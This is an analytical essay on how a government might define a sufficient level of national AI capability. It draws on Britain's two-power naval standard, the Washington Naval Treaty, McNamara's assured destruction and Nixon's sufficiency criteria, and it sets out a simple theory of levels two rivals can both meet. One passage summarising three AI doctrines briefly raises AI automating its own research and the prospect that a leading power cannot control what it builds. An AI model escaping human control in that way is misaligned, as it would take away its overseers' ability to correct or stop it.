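# Defining a Sufficient Level of National AI Capability

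## What "enough" means and why AI lacks an agreed unit

A sufficient level of national AI capability is the amount a country needs for a stated purpose, whether or not a rival has more. For most governments, the first purpose is to keep their people safe, so in practice the question is how much AI capability that requires. Presidents and ministers often talk about leading in AI, but they rarely say how much would be enough.

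Strategists have separate words for the levels a country might aim at. Superiority is a level clearly above every rival's, parity is rough equality with a rival on a stated measure, and sufficiency is a level that achieves its purpose even if a rival has more. The difference is like that between town councils planning flood walls along a river. A council that wants superiority builds the highest wall in the valley and has to build again whenever a neighbour raises its own. A council that wants parity copies the wall on the opposite bank. A council that wants sufficiency asks an engineer how high the river is likely to rise in a century, builds to that height, and can then stop.

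Nuclear forces give the usual military example. A country seeks superiority when it wants clearly more weapons than its enemy, and parity when it wants about as many. It seeks sufficiency when it wants enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and still do unbearable damage in return, which is close to the first of the criteria that the Nixon administration adopted in 1969. Unlike a flood, the attack that a nuclear force must survive grows when the enemy builds missiles. A sufficient level can be absolute, meaning that it is fixed without reference to what a rival has, like the height an engineer sets for a flood wall. It can also be relative, meaning that planners state it as a ratio, a margin or a delay against a rival.

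A security-only standard treats a country's AI capability as sufficient if it protects the country from attack and coercion. It leaves out prestige, market share and growth, which official language tends to mix in. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the American government's website, describes a race whose winner will set global standards and gain both economic and security benefits. Losing the world chatbot market would not make a country fail a security-only standard, as long as its power grid, hospitals and armed forces kept working. Security and commercial success are not fully separate, though, because a company's sales pay for chips on which its government may later depend.

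### What a government could count

Most of what people now call AI consists of large models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains a model by passing huge quantities of text, images or computer code through it and adjusting those numbers until its predictions improve, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each answer from the finished model takes little processing power by comparison, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also needs a vast number of chips to run it. Compute is the processing power used for both training and running models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

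Four measures could in principle express how much AI a country has, or how safe it is:

- Compute stocks: the processing power of the AI chips that a country holds.
- Frontier model performance: the results that a country's best models achieve on tests of skills such as programming, science or hacking.
- Deployment scale: how much AI is in actual use across the economy, government and armed forces.
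- Defensive coverage: the share of what a country must protect that it has in fact secured against AI-enabled attack.

### Four tests of a unit

For two governments to define "enough" in a shared unit, the unit must meet four conditions. People must be able to count it, and outsiders must be able to check the count, because no government will rest its safety on a rival's word. One unit must mean the same thing in both countries. The number must also keep a stable relation to the harm that people fear, so that a level that protects a country this year still protects it a few years later.

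Nuclear warheads are the obvious comparison, but they only partly work as a unit of capability. A country can easily count its own warheads. Outsiders can see missile silos from satellites but cannot see warheads in a bunker, so negotiators have relied on launchers, inspections and counting rules. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic forces, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. One warhead may also have hundreds of times the explosive power of another. Warheads do have a stable relation to harm, since a weapon that could destroy a city in 1970 could still destroy it today, but the weapon must survive an attack and reach its target. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) explains the strength of the American deterrent without giving a number of warheads. It says that submarines hide, land-based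 missiles are scattered over a large territory, bombers can change their alert status, and no single breakthrough defeats all three.

AI capability is hard to count because a trained model is a file, and anyone who holds it can run as many copies as their chips allow. Chips can be counted, but the same chips yield different amounts of capability with different software. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Brookings Institution scholar Kyle Chan (2026) described how Chinese laboratories get more from a limited supply of chips. They build models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and they store the models' numbers in less precise formats. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation moves some capability between countries without any chips crossing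 a border, although Chan stresses that it improves a model only to a limited extent and does not explain all of the Chinese progress. It is also unclear which country should be credited with a model's capability. The customer service agent of Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download. That capability could be counted toward either country, or both.

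Checking is harder still, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show which model runs inside. Carlos Perez, who directs security intelligence at the firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies also hold unreleased models, and the US government learns about these largely from the companies. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, published by the news agency IANS, relays a commentator's argument from November 2026 that Washington depends on private firms to assess the most powerful systems. The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September fits this argument. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits or evaluations, but no federal agency can enforce the promise.

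The United States and China are concentrating on different things. American companies spend most heavily on scale and on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In Chan's account, Chinese policymakers are competing at once in model efficiency, adoption, robots and other physical uses, and domestic chipmaking. The United States leads when countries are ranked by their best model, while China leads in downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

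The terminology is also unsettled. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order, signed by Trump on 29 September 2026, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Researchers normally reserve that word for hypothetical systems that surpass the brightest human minds in every field. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, so the new term came into use without one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi Jinping had accepted the new term. Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" when the two leaders met again in November.

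The relation between AI capability and harm is the least stable of all. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), a speech Sullivan gave as President Biden's national security adviser, lists speed first among the things that set AI apart from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons. A model that could break into a poorly maintained power grid this spring may fail once the grid's operators have repaired the flaws, and a better model may succeed again by autumn. The harm also depends on the user. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems and operational data. By that reasoning, two countries with equal scores on every test could pose very different threats.

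### What governments say they aim at

American officials once worked with something close to a stated margin. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered on 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) said that earlier policy on export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He dropped that rule for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where he said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

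The old rule set a finite level relative to China. An official could count the generations between the best American chip and the best Chinese chip and see whether the lead was large enough. No such comparison can show that a lead is as large as possible, because a larger one is always imaginable. Sullivan argued that progress in computing supports military modernisation, scientific discovery and economic growth together, so even a small concession in chips would affect many fields. He was discussing chips and export controls, and he set no goal for AI as a whole. But AI chips provide the compute that AI needs, and the following month the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans had assumed their lead over China was durable, and that the assumption "has not been borne out".

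The Trump administration has kept the open-ended aim and stated it more strongly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A White House fact sheet from the same month, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the country as continuing to "dominate globally". In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep America in the lead worldwide. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Clayton's explanation: "The risk of not being first is high." Michael Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the June directives as a turn toward caution. If so,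 the caution concerns how the government handles advanced models, since the aim is still superiority.

The June memorandum contains two more modest targets. Trump tells officials to plan for "adequate access" to advanced computing across the national security agencies, without saying how much is adequate. He also tells them to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to government staff. This second target is parity with the American public rather than with a rival, and an auditor could test it by comparing release dates.

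The August strategy distinguishes more between levels of advantage. Sarah Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, notes that no administration had published a document with this title since 1995. The strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy. The difference may reflect a judgement that nobody can hold a clear lead in a field that moves so fast, or it may be a drafter's choice. The passage that sets these priorities defines neither phrase.

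Alex Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, lay out the reasoning that would make any finite lead too small. They call it the dominance doctrine, and it runs in steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research.
2. The pace of progress then depends on how good those systems are, so whoever has the better ones improves faster, and a gap of a few months widens instead of closing.
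3. The leader turns its advantage into weapons and defences that rivals cannot answer, perhaps including the means to disable a nuclear arsenal before it can fire back.

If all of this holds, parity cannot last and a country slightly behind is not safe. But every step is a forecast, and the doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it has built. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine deny that assumption, and they believe no national level of capability protects anyone. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without letting one country prevail over all the rest. Their view leaves the most room for a sufficient level of the ordinary kind. The Cipher Brief presents the opposite case to the dominance doctrine, that a lead of a few months is militarily almost meaningless because armed forces take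 years to absorb new technology. So observers who agree on the size of a gap can still disagree about whether it matters.

Chinese leaders describe their aims in milder terms. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, reports that Xi called for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he also said both countries should keep AI under human control. In July, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These are diplomatic statements to foreign audiences, and none includes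 a quantity.

The domestic plans are more concrete. Chan reads the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as programmes to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He also says the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls. Of China's aims, self-sufficiency in chips comes nearest to an absolute level, because China could achieve it even with chips worse than American ones. The American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026, as The Cipher Brief reports it, concluded that Beijing means to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. That is a rival's reading, and it need not contradict Chan's, since a country could try to lead through wide use rather than by having the best model.

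None of these American or Chinese texts defines a sufficient level of AI capability. Trump's June memorandum provides for a classified annex, so an unpublished figure may exist. Other governments have their own AI strategies, but no threshold from them has become a common reference.

The closest thing to a definition of "enough" is in the August strategy, where the White House defines technological resilience partly as making sure that adversaries' advances are "very unlikely to upset" the country's ability to protect its vital interests. This is a test of outcomes, which the United States could pass even if a rival led in some areas. In the same vein, the White House writes in the surrounding pages that the United States will not automatically copy an adversary's offensive systems where a cheaper defence exists, that mutual restraint can sometimes serve it better than competition, and that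 the goal for critical systems is "graceful degradation" because complete protection is rarely affordable. To turn the definition into a standard, officials would have to say which interests they mean, how unlikely is "very unlikely", and over what period. The Super Intelligence Force may help identify some of those interests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report and will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply.

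## The historical record of sufficient navies and nuclear forces

Ships and missiles are much easier to count than AI models, but earlier governments still had difficulty deciding how many were enough. Britain set a level for its navy in 1889, five naval powers agreed on a ratio of battleships in 1922, and American officials wrote criteria for nuclear forces in the 1960s. Ministers and officers in each period could count the weapons fairly well, but they argued over which weapons to count, which rival to count against, and what the total should achieve.

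### Britain's two-power standard

On 7 March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, asked the House of Commons for 70 new warships at a cost of £21.5 million. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he had studied earlier ministers' speeches to find out what standard they worked to. He concluded that the leading idea was that the fleet should "at least be equal to the naval strength of any two other countries". Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act that spring, and the rule became known as the two-power standard.

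The cost of meeting the standard depended on what other countries built. Hamilton explained that an earlier minister had claimed to meet it when Europe had only one other considerable naval power. By 1889 four or five countries were spending heavily, and matching any two of them required a much larger fleet. The Commons could either pay more to keep the standard or accept less protection than before.

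According to Hansard, another member had argued in December 1888 that the standard "should be based on what it has to protect". That would have set an absolute level based on trade routes and ports. Hamilton thought trade was a poor guide because merchant tonnage had grown mostly through larger and faster ships, which were better at escaping raiders. He gave more weight to the force that enemies could send against those ships.

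In May 1889, a critic of the plan asked what Britain would do if France responded by building more ships. According to Hansard, he told the House that estimates based on other countries' ships were "always erroneous" and pointed out that a British ironclad, the *Sultan*, had sunk since Hamilton presented his figures. France and Russia did raise their naval spending, and Haas and Witkoski (2023) conclude that Britain had unwittingly started a European arms race. But France and Russia had other reasons to arm, including their rivalry with Germany, so the British programme probably explains only part of the increase.

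Hamilton told the Commons that supremacy at sea "is measured by the number of battle ships we can put into line". The same speech gives reasons to doubt that measure. Two years earlier he had hoped that Britain would never need to lay down another battleship, because torpedo boats had come into use and France had almost stopped building armoured ships. New guns and explosives then brought battleships back into favour. Some ships from the previous programme had waited years for their guns, so a count of hulls overstated the fleet's strength. Only ten of the 70 new ships were battleships. Hamilton assigned 20 of the smaller vessels to scout for them and wanted the other 40 to operate in squadrons or alone.

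Britain's fast shipyards made the standard workable. Hamilton promised all ten battleships within four and a half years, and said that France took nearly ten years to finish one. Britain could therefore see what its rivals had started and still finish first, while a slower builder would have had to guess their plans years ahead.

By December 1893 a member of Parliament could call the two-power standard the country's "minimum standard of security", according to Hansard, and he applied it to France and Russia, the next two strongest navies in Europe. In 1908 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted a stricter version, a 10 per cent margin over the combined strength of the next two powers. In Hansard's *Two Power Navy Standard*, one member presses him on whether he meant those powers wherever they might be, and another asks him to consider abandoning the standard. The difficulty was that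 the United States by then had one of the largest fleets in the world, and few people in London expected to fight it.

The unit for measuring naval strength also changed after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship was faster and carried far more heavy guns than any earlier battleship, which made Britain's own large stock of older ships second-rate. In The Spectator's *The Naval Situation* (1909), a correspondent was amazed that "universal agreement" about the navy's strength had so quickly become almost a scare. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, announced a new target of 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. The purpose he gave for the target remains more relevant than the number. In a speech reported by The Spectator, he said Britain could never let another navy come close enough in strength "to deflect or restrict our political action by purely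 naval pressure".

### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, Britain could not afford to outbuild the United States. In February 1922, thirty-three years after Hamilton's speech, it accepted equality with a single rival by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

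The delegates first had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without its fuel. This definition suited countries whose ships crossed oceans and therefore carried a lot of oil.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60. They reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have had 1.43 times Japan's tonnage at a ratio of 10 to 7, just below that threshold, and 1.67 times at 10 to 6, which was above it. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that its delegates would settle for less. Tokyo accepted the lower figure after Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases, since a fleet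 without nearby bases fights at a disadvantage. The tonnage Japan needed to feel safe therefore depended partly on docks and coastal guns, which the ratio did not count.

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches. Countries could build as many ships below these limits as they liked, and the major navies were soon building cruisers close to both limits, at about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. Japan also invested in powerful destroyers and long-range submarines. The treaty set separate tonnage limits for aircraft carriers and let the signatories convert a few unfinished battlecruisers into them. Most admirals then saw carriers as support for the battle fleet, but twenty years later carriers played a decisive part in the Pacific war.

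Diplomats tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The British delegation said that its trade routes required about 70 cruisers whatever anyone else had, while the Americans wanted equality in total tonnage. Britain was asking for an absolute level and the United States for a relative one, and no single number could satisfy both. A treaty signed in London in 1930 did limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it exempted most ships under 600 tons. Japan then designed torpedo boats to fit under that limit and loaded them with so many weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. That December Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

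The Washington Naval Treaty worked on its own terms for more than a decade. The signatories scrapped dozens of battleships and started very few new ones, but they moved their money and engineers to types of ship that the treaty's ratio did not cover.

### Assured destruction

Nuclear weapons seem to offer a more natural stopping point, because a country gains little by destroying the same city twice. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, needed one because the armed services kept asking for more weapons. In December 1964, their requests included 200 additional Minuteman missiles and a new bomber that might cost more than $11 billion.

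Robert McNamara defined a sufficient nuclear force as one capable of "assured destruction", meaning that it could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum to President Johnson, he admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction that required. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 55 million people, nearly a quarter of the Soviet population, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. He wrote that any industrialised nation would find this intolerable and should therefore be deterred.

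His staff then estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, would do if they reached Soviet cities. They made one estimate assuming the few fallout shelters the Soviet Union had and another assuming a national shelter programme.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Deaths with existing shelters (millions) | Deaths with national shelters (millions) | Industry destroyed (%) |
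|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 17 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 32 | 65 |
| 400 | 68 | 51 | 74 |
| 800 | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 87 | 79 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 95 | 80 |

With existing shelters, 400 warheads comfortably met both of McNamara's thresholds. Quadrupling the number to 1,600 added only six percentage points to the industrial damage. Damage levels off because a country has a limited number of large cities. The same memorandum shows that the hundred largest Soviet cities held about 24 per cent of the population and 64 per cent of industry, and that the next hundred added only six points of population and nine of industry.

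Those first two shares are close to the destruction that McNamara called intolerable. He did not present the thresholds as a reading of the city list, but the resemblance suggests that the shape of the curve influenced them. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon office that produced such estimates, later gave a similar account in their book *How Much Is Enough?* According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the standard had by then become 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Enthoven and Smith called it a "judgment" reached by the secretary and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public. By their figures, 200 delivered warheads would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, and larger attacks brought sharply diminishing returns for their cost. None of this was evidence about what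 would frighten Soviet leaders.

McNamara refused to set a similar goal for protecting Americans. He argued in his memorandum that the Soviet Union could keep the share of Americans who survived at or below 80 per cent by building more missiles, apparently at much lower cost than the defences those missiles would offset. A goal of near-complete protection would therefore have given the United States no point at which to stop building defences.

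The required level of damage was fixed, but the force needed to inflict it depended on Soviet forces, because the warheads had to survive a Soviet attack and get past Soviet defences. In late 1966, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara tested his plans against a worst case in which the Soviet Union had both accurate multiple-warhead missiles and a large missile defence. He judged that the American force would still be adequate if the Pentagon put new Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines and added devices to help warheads get through.

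He was less successful at forecasting the Soviet force. He expected between 660 and 1,000 intercontinental missile launchers by 1971, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction. President Nixon could still report in 1971 that most American retaliatory forces were secure from attack. A standard defined relative to the Soviet force would have failed under an error of that size.

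The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, never accepted assured destruction as enough. They wanted clear superiority and a heavy missile defence, according to Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (2013). Outside government, the debate had become one between superiority and parity, and some strategists thought both ideas useless for deciding how much to buy. In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968), a strategist who had invented the distinction between "first-strike" and "second-strike" forces called "superiority" and "parity" too vague to shape anything. He urged planners to stop matching missile for missile and work out what stated American objectives required.

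### Nixon's four criteria

Richard Nixon campaigned on restoring American superiority and took office in January 1969. Within weeks, the officers who planned nuclear targets told him that the Soviet Union would come out "ahead or equal" in a nuclear exchange. They estimated that 58 to 87 per cent of Soviet citizens would survive, compared with 31 to 64 per cent of Americans, mainly because Soviet warheads carried more explosive power and Americans lived closer together. Nixon called this an "astounding change" since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

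His staff drafted four conditions for a sufficient force. At a meeting on 18 June Nixon complained that they seemed to add up to massive retaliation, and he said that this was not adequate. Six days later he adopted them anyway. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), also known as National Security Decision Memorandum 16, directed every agency to use them when it considered American strategic forces:

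1. Maintain high confidence that American forces could strike back well enough to deter an all-out surprise attack. This is an absolute level, because it depends on how much retaliation would deter Soviet leaders, whatever the size of their own arsenal.
2. Maintain forces that leave the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis. This concerns the rival's incentives.
3. Ensure that a nuclear war could not cost the United States "significantly more" lives and industry than it cost the Soviet Union. This is a relative level.
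4. Deploy defences that keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low. This is absolute, since planners can set the acceptable damage without any comparison.

Unlike a required number of weapons, the rule about crisis incentives can become harder to satisfy as a country buys more weapons. If a country puts many accurate warheads on missiles in fixed silos, those missiles can destroy an enemy's silos, so the enemy fears losing its own force. The missiles are also easy to target, so the enemy can remove the danger by firing first. Fewer warheads, or the same number hidden in submarines, might leave both countries safer.

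By the estimates Nixon had heard in February, the United States might already have been failing the rule about comparative damage. He attached no numbers to any of the four rules, so nobody could say how many more deaths counted as "significantly more" or how much confidence counted as "high".

The Joint Chiefs wanted a fifth criterion, the ability to secure a relatively favourable outcome if deterrence failed. Civilian Pentagon officials objected that this did not describe "a specific capability which can be achieved", and Nixon left the criterion out. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, noted that the criteria had to serve as a basis for the coming arms talks with Moscow, where a demand for relative advantage had no chance of being accepted.

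In February 1971 Nixon explained the idea publicly in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, a passage of his annual foreign policy report. He defined sufficiency narrowly, in military terms, as enough force to deter an attack. He also defined it more broadly, in political terms, as enough to prevent the United States and its allies "from being coerced", which is close to Churchill's purpose for the navy. He then added an upper limit, so a government could now miss sufficiency by building too much. He said American forces should have numbers, characteristics and deployments that the Soviet Union "cannot reasonably interpret as being intended to threaten a disarming attack".

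The two sides could still disagree about where the ceiling was. Nixon was deploying MIRVs, several warheads on one missile that can each hit a separate target. He wrote that American MIRVs lacked the numbers, accuracy and explosive power to threaten Soviet land-based missiles. Senator Edward Brooke thought they threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate, and he wanted to freeze their development.

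### Did the word mean anything?

When asked what sufficiency meant, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard said it was "a good word to use in a speech" but that beyond this, "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing". The arms control historian Michael Krepon quotes the remark in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Packard had chaired the interagency group whose studies led to the four criteria.

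A good deal of evidence supports him. Poole titles his account "Old Wine in a New Bottle" and finds that Nixon kept his predecessor's plans and programmes without significant change. He reasons that the strategy cannot have changed very much if the weapons and the war plan stayed basically the same. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger chose the word "sufficiency" because a Democratic Congress would not pay for superiority. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that such criteria could become "protective umbrellas for unchecked strategic expansionism". He also complained that he had to learn of the criteria from press reports because the administration had not made them public. If a standard is secret, it cannot reassure a rival, and legislators can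 do little to hold a president to it.

But the criteria decided some arguments. When Nixon adopted them, he invalidated a planning document that the Joint Chiefs had circulated four days earlier. The Chiefs proposed their fifth criterion again in several later planning rounds, and civilian officials rejected it each time. In June 1971 those officials allowed war plans that aimed to limit damage, but barred the services from buying new forces specifically for that purpose. The Chiefs would hardly have spent two years trying to amend a text they considered meaningless. The criteria seem to have influenced what the United States declined to buy more than what it bought.

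They also helped make arms talks possible. Krepon explains in *Sufficient Deterrence* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that neither government could accept the other's superiority, so both had to give up superiority as an objective before they could negotiate. The word "sufficiency" let Nixon do this without telling his supporters that he had settled for parity. This defence is compatible with Packard's joke, because a vague word can be useful in diplomacy and still give little help to someone deciding how many missiles to order.

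### Launchers, warheads and megatons

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental and submarine-based missiles. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618, and the agreement also allowed the Soviet Union more submarine launchers. But the United States had more than twice as many warheads, largely because of MIRVs, and many more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

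The two sides also disagreed about which weapons were strategic. Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft based in Europe, since these could reach Soviet territory with nuclear bombs, but the Americans refused. The agreement also left out the Soviet medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe, for which McNamara had counted about 700 launchers in 1966. Someone in Britain or West Germany would therefore have assessed the balance differently from the negotiators.

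In response to the unequal totals, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty give the United States equal levels. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. They then needed a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs, since a satellite cannot see inside a nose cone. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs once a country had tested that type with them. Both governments could check this count, although it was not the true number of MIRVed missiles.

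Analysts looked for a fairer unit in "equivalent megatonnage", which estimates the area that a force could devastate. A blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. The damaged area grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the yield to the power 2/3. For a force of identical warheads:

equivalent megatonnage = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

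A missile with ten 50-kiloton warheads, roughly the load of an American Poseidon, rates higher than a missile with a single one-megaton warhead when each warhead is measured by the square of the cube root of its yield in megatons. For a 50-kiloton (0.05-megaton) warhead, the cube root is about 0.368 and its square about 0.136. Ten of them total 1.36 units, compared with 1 for the single large warhead.

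| Measure | One 1-megaton warhead | Ten 50-kiloton warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1 | 1 |
| Warheads | 1 | 10 |
| Total yield (megatons) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 1 | 1.36 |

If one missile carries ten times as many warheads as another but has half the total yield, the two are equal when counted by launchers, yet the first can destroy about a third more area. A government that wanted to look weak or strong could therefore cite accurate figures to support either impression.

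Dividing a fixed yield equally among *n* warheads multiplies equivalent megatonnage by the cube root of *n*. McNamara's worst case was that the Soviet Union might put six three-megaton warheads on its largest missile, the SS-9. Together, those warheads would have about 12.5 equivalent megatons, compared with 6.9 for a single 18-megaton warhead.

Equivalent megatonnage works for cities and other soft targets that cover a wide area, but even there some analysts changed the exponent to 1/2 for yields above one megaton, because a very large blast extends beyond most cities. Accuracy matters much more against a concrete silo. The usual measure of power against silos divides equivalent megatonnage by the square of the typical miss distance, so halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. McNamara assumed that the typical miss of the SS-9's warheads would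 shrink from 2,000 to 1,500 feet within a year. That would have raised this measure for the SS-9 by 78 per cent, with no change in launchers, warheads, yield or equivalent megatonnage. Nixon wrote more generally in 1971 that the strategic position could change "even with numbers held constant".

Governments thinking about AI can borrow more from the purposes in these documents than from the units. They could restate for AI the aims of preventing attack and coercion, removing a rival's reason to strike first, and limiting the harm from small attacks, though the record leaves open whether two rivals can both have enough at once. Negotiators used tons, launchers and MIRVed missiles as proxies for those aims, largely because both sides could check them. The proxies were useful for a time, partly because the weapons changed slowly. A British yard in 1889 needed more than three years to build a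 first-class battleship, so a count that was accurate at one conference was still roughly right at the next.

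## The theory of absolute and relative levels

Before counting chips or warheads, a government can test a proposed standard by asking whether it and its rival could both meet the standard at the same time. If they cannot, at least one will always have a reason to build more. Britain's two-power standard fails this test, because two countries cannot each have a navy as large as the other's and a third country's combined.

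### Rules that two rivals can both meet

A standard can be an absolute level, a relative level or an outcome test. An outcome test specifies something that a rival must be unable to do, such as shut down the country's power grid for more than a day.

Two rivals can usually both reach an absolute level. If "enough" means 100,000 advanced chips, one country's purchase does not stop the other from buying its own, as long as the world's factories can supply both. But an absolute level chosen for security often depends on what rivals can do. A country may want enough AI capacity to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do, and that amount rises as the attackers improve. McNamara's fixed level of damage had the same problem, since the force needed to inflict it depended on the Soviet arsenal.

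Two countries can both reach the same relative level only if it is low enough. Suppose they hold amounts A and B of some capability, and each wants at least k times as much as the other. Then A must be at least k × B, and B must be at least k × A, so A must be at least k² × A, which is possible only if k is 1 or less. Two countries therefore cannot each have at least twice as much as the other, and they can each have at least as much as the other only if they are equal. But they can each have at least 70 per cent of the other's amount, as long as neither has more than about 1.43 times as much (1 divided by 0.7).

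Rivals may also want different ratios. If one country wants at least k times its rival's amount and the rival wants at least m times the first country's, both can succeed only if k × m is no more than 1. In the Washington naval talks, the United States demanded a ratio of 10 to 6 (k = 1.67), while the Japanese naval staff wanted 70 per cent of American strength (m = 0.7). The product was 1.17, so no pair of fleets could have satisfied both. Once Tokyo accepted 60 per cent, the product was exactly 1, and only a ratio of 10 to 6 could satisfy both.

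The same reasoning applies to margins and lags (a lag is the time between one country reaching a capability and another matching it). Two countries can each be no more than six months behind the other, but they cannot both be six months ahead. A rule that allows a deficit also leaves room for estimation errors, which are large for AI capability. If both countries insist on full equality, any error in the estimate makes one of them believe it has fallen short.

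Whether two rivals can both pass an outcome test depends on the outcome. Two countries can both be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, but they cannot both be able to defeat each other. Whether both can withstand an attack depends on the technology. Let c be the amount of capability a defender needs to offset one unit of an attacker's. In this crude model, country A is safe if its capability is at least c times country B's. This has the same form as the ratio rule, but c depends on the technology, whereas k depended on a government's ambitions. If c is 0.5, both countries are safe as long as neither has more than twice the other's capability. If c is 2, at least one of them is always exposed.

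| Rule | Can two rivals both meet it? |
|---|---|
| Own at least a fixed amount | Yes, if supplies allow |
| At least twice the rival | No |
| At least equal to the rival | Only when exactly equal |
| At least 70 per cent of the rival | Yes, while neither has more than 1.43 times the other |
| At least six months ahead | No |
| No more than six months behind | Yes |
| Able to withstand the rival's attack | Possibly, if defending costs no more than attacking |

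### The security dilemma

Countries that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. The standard explanation is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy threatened every country that had a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

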